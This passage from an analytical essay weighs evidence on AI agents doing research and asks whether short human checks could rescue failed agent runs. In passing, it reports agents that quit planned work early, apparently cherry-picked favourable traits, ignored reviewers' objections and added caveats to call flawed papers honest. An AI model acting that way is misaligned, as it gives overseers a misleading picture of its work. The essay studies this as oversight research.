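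These capabilities are also getting harder to measure, according to the title of Kinniment and colleagues' November update. Newsroom America reports that the update included more open-ended tasks and that models did worse where the work needed judgement, such as scoring philosophical arguments, where they were worse than people. Training by trial and error works well for code and mathematics because a computer can check the answer at once. It is much harder to apply to decisions such as which research direction to pursue, because nobody may know for months whether the choice was right.

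Models' judgement seems to be improving. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it. Its staff still judged none of the designs useful. METR (2026) also found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step up from Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

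Results from ordinary work are also weaker than benchmark results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons at 80% reliability and found that estimates on METR's scale were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

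Naam's ratios depend on converting a general capability index into METR's hours, and company staff choose which tasks to hand over, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. However, OpenAI has reported the same pattern, with its models doing worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original ones. This is a reason to base the length of a subtask on the agent's record on similar work, since a subtask that seems short enough based on a benchmark may be too long for a messy research codebase.

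### What a person and an agent do together

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which people and agents worked together. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

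Random assignment makes this better evidence than a company's comparison of this year's output with last year's, because people couldn't choose the model that suited them. But both groups had a person in charge, so the speed-up shows only the effect of a better model. Measuring the person's effect would require comparing these results with those of the same models working alone on the same script.

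A person may also add little on this task. The agent can measure running time itself, and in the August study human direction made no difference on problems with a score. The drop in human time from eight hours to 4.4 could mean that people steered more efficiently or that Fable 5 needed less steering.

### Could a short human check have rescued the failed runs?

Most failures in the open-ended runs occurred at a few decisions. The agents could find a fault in a GPU cluster or a statistical test without help, but they dropped ideas after weak tests and kept a poor design after every reviewer had objected to it. This seems to favor splitting the work, because if an agent can handle days of implementation and debugging, a person might need to step in only when it decides whether to drop an idea, keep it or redesign the experiment.

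In the personas run, the plan listed three methods and 42 hours, but the agent stopped after one method and five hours. A researcher could have noticed this in a minute and sent the agent back to test the other two. At $150 an hour, an hour of her time adds 5% to the cost of a $3,000 run. If such runs succeed 30% of the time, which was the collaborators' median guess beforehand, the check would pay for itself by raising that rate to just over 31.5%.

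A daily check by a researcher would have come too late to stop both agents from giving up their most ambitious goals, which they did within the first ten hours. It would be better for the agent to ask the researcher before dropping a hypothesis or ending a stage early. Kirgis and colleagues barred the agents from starting to write for the first 48 hours, but let another AI agent waive the rule if the exploration looked sufficient. A person could make that decision instead.

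The main reason for doubt is that the agents already had good criticism. A human grader complained that the personas agent had apparently hand-picked its traits, but the agent's own AI reviewer had already called them the "friendliest possible case". In the other run, the human grader's main objection was that six failed statistics don't prove that no statistic could work, and the AI reviewer had pointed this out too. The agents responded to such criticism by adding qualifications until they could call the paper honest. They might well have done the same if a person had written those comments in the same place.

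A person could still say which objection mattered most and refuse to let the work continue, neither of which the AI reviewers did. They listed the fatal problems among many small ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. An agent can also answer a comment with a caveat, but a caveat isn't enough if a person requires a new experiment on traits chosen by a fixed rule before the work continues.

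A little evidence suggests that agents respond to this kind of push. The personas agent tried a new method after the researchers extended its deadline, though by then it had less than a day left. In the ten-week architecture study, the agent left its first long plateau only after people changed what it was allowed to do. But direct instructions don't always produce good work. Both agents rewrote their papers when the researchers asked for clearer writing, but the graders still found the results very hard to read.

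Refusing a bad design is also much easier than finding a better one. The agent working on tables had already tried six approaches, and sending it back to explore might have produced a seventh of the same kind. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected one of the main faults by using real data, but the project still failed. If the agent can't find a good alternative, the person has to supply one. The original authors could probably do that in half an hour because they had spent months on the question. Another researcher might need days of reading first, and would then be doing a large part of the research herself.

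People also reject good ideas. Wen and colleagues report that their agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. If each hypothesis had needed the researchers' approval, they might have blocked some of those directions. It makes sense to let the agent try an idea when a half-hour run can test it. A veto is more useful when the test would take days, but a wrong veto is then also harder to discover.

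This suggests that the person should mostly check the reasons for dropping an idea, and leave the agent to judge how promising the idea is. When Fable 5.1 gave up on SDPO, a reviewer who saw only the poor results would probably have agreed. But she could have asked whether the code reproduced any known result, and how large an effect the experiment could have detected. Both questions have fairly short answers that another agent can verify. The same questions would also have helped in the two rejected projects, where the agents dropped hypotheses after tests too small to rule them out.

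None of these studies tests whether such a check works. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, people intervened only over software, deadlines and readability. In Chen and colleagues' study, people contributed ideas at the start, on problems that had a score. Gao and colleagues did not compare Meta's A-MLE with the same agent running without its gates.

A direct test of steering would be to save an agent's state when it decides to drop an idea, then continue the run both with and without half an hour of advice from a researcher who hasn't seen the answer. Graders would judge the resulting papers without knowing which runs had help. In a third group of runs, an AI reviewer could give the same half-hour of advice and have the power to stop the run. This would show whether the difference came from the person's judgement or from the power to stop the run.

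The cost helps explain why small studies can't settle this. If the check raised the chance of an acceptable paper from 10% to 40%, an experiment would need about 32 runs with it and 32 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At $3,000 each, that is up to $192,000 in model credits before paying for GPUs, researchers or graders. Starting each pair of runs from the same saved state would reduce the bill, since the two would share their first hours of work. Scoring the papers on a scale instead of accepting or rejecting them would probably reduce the number of runs needed.
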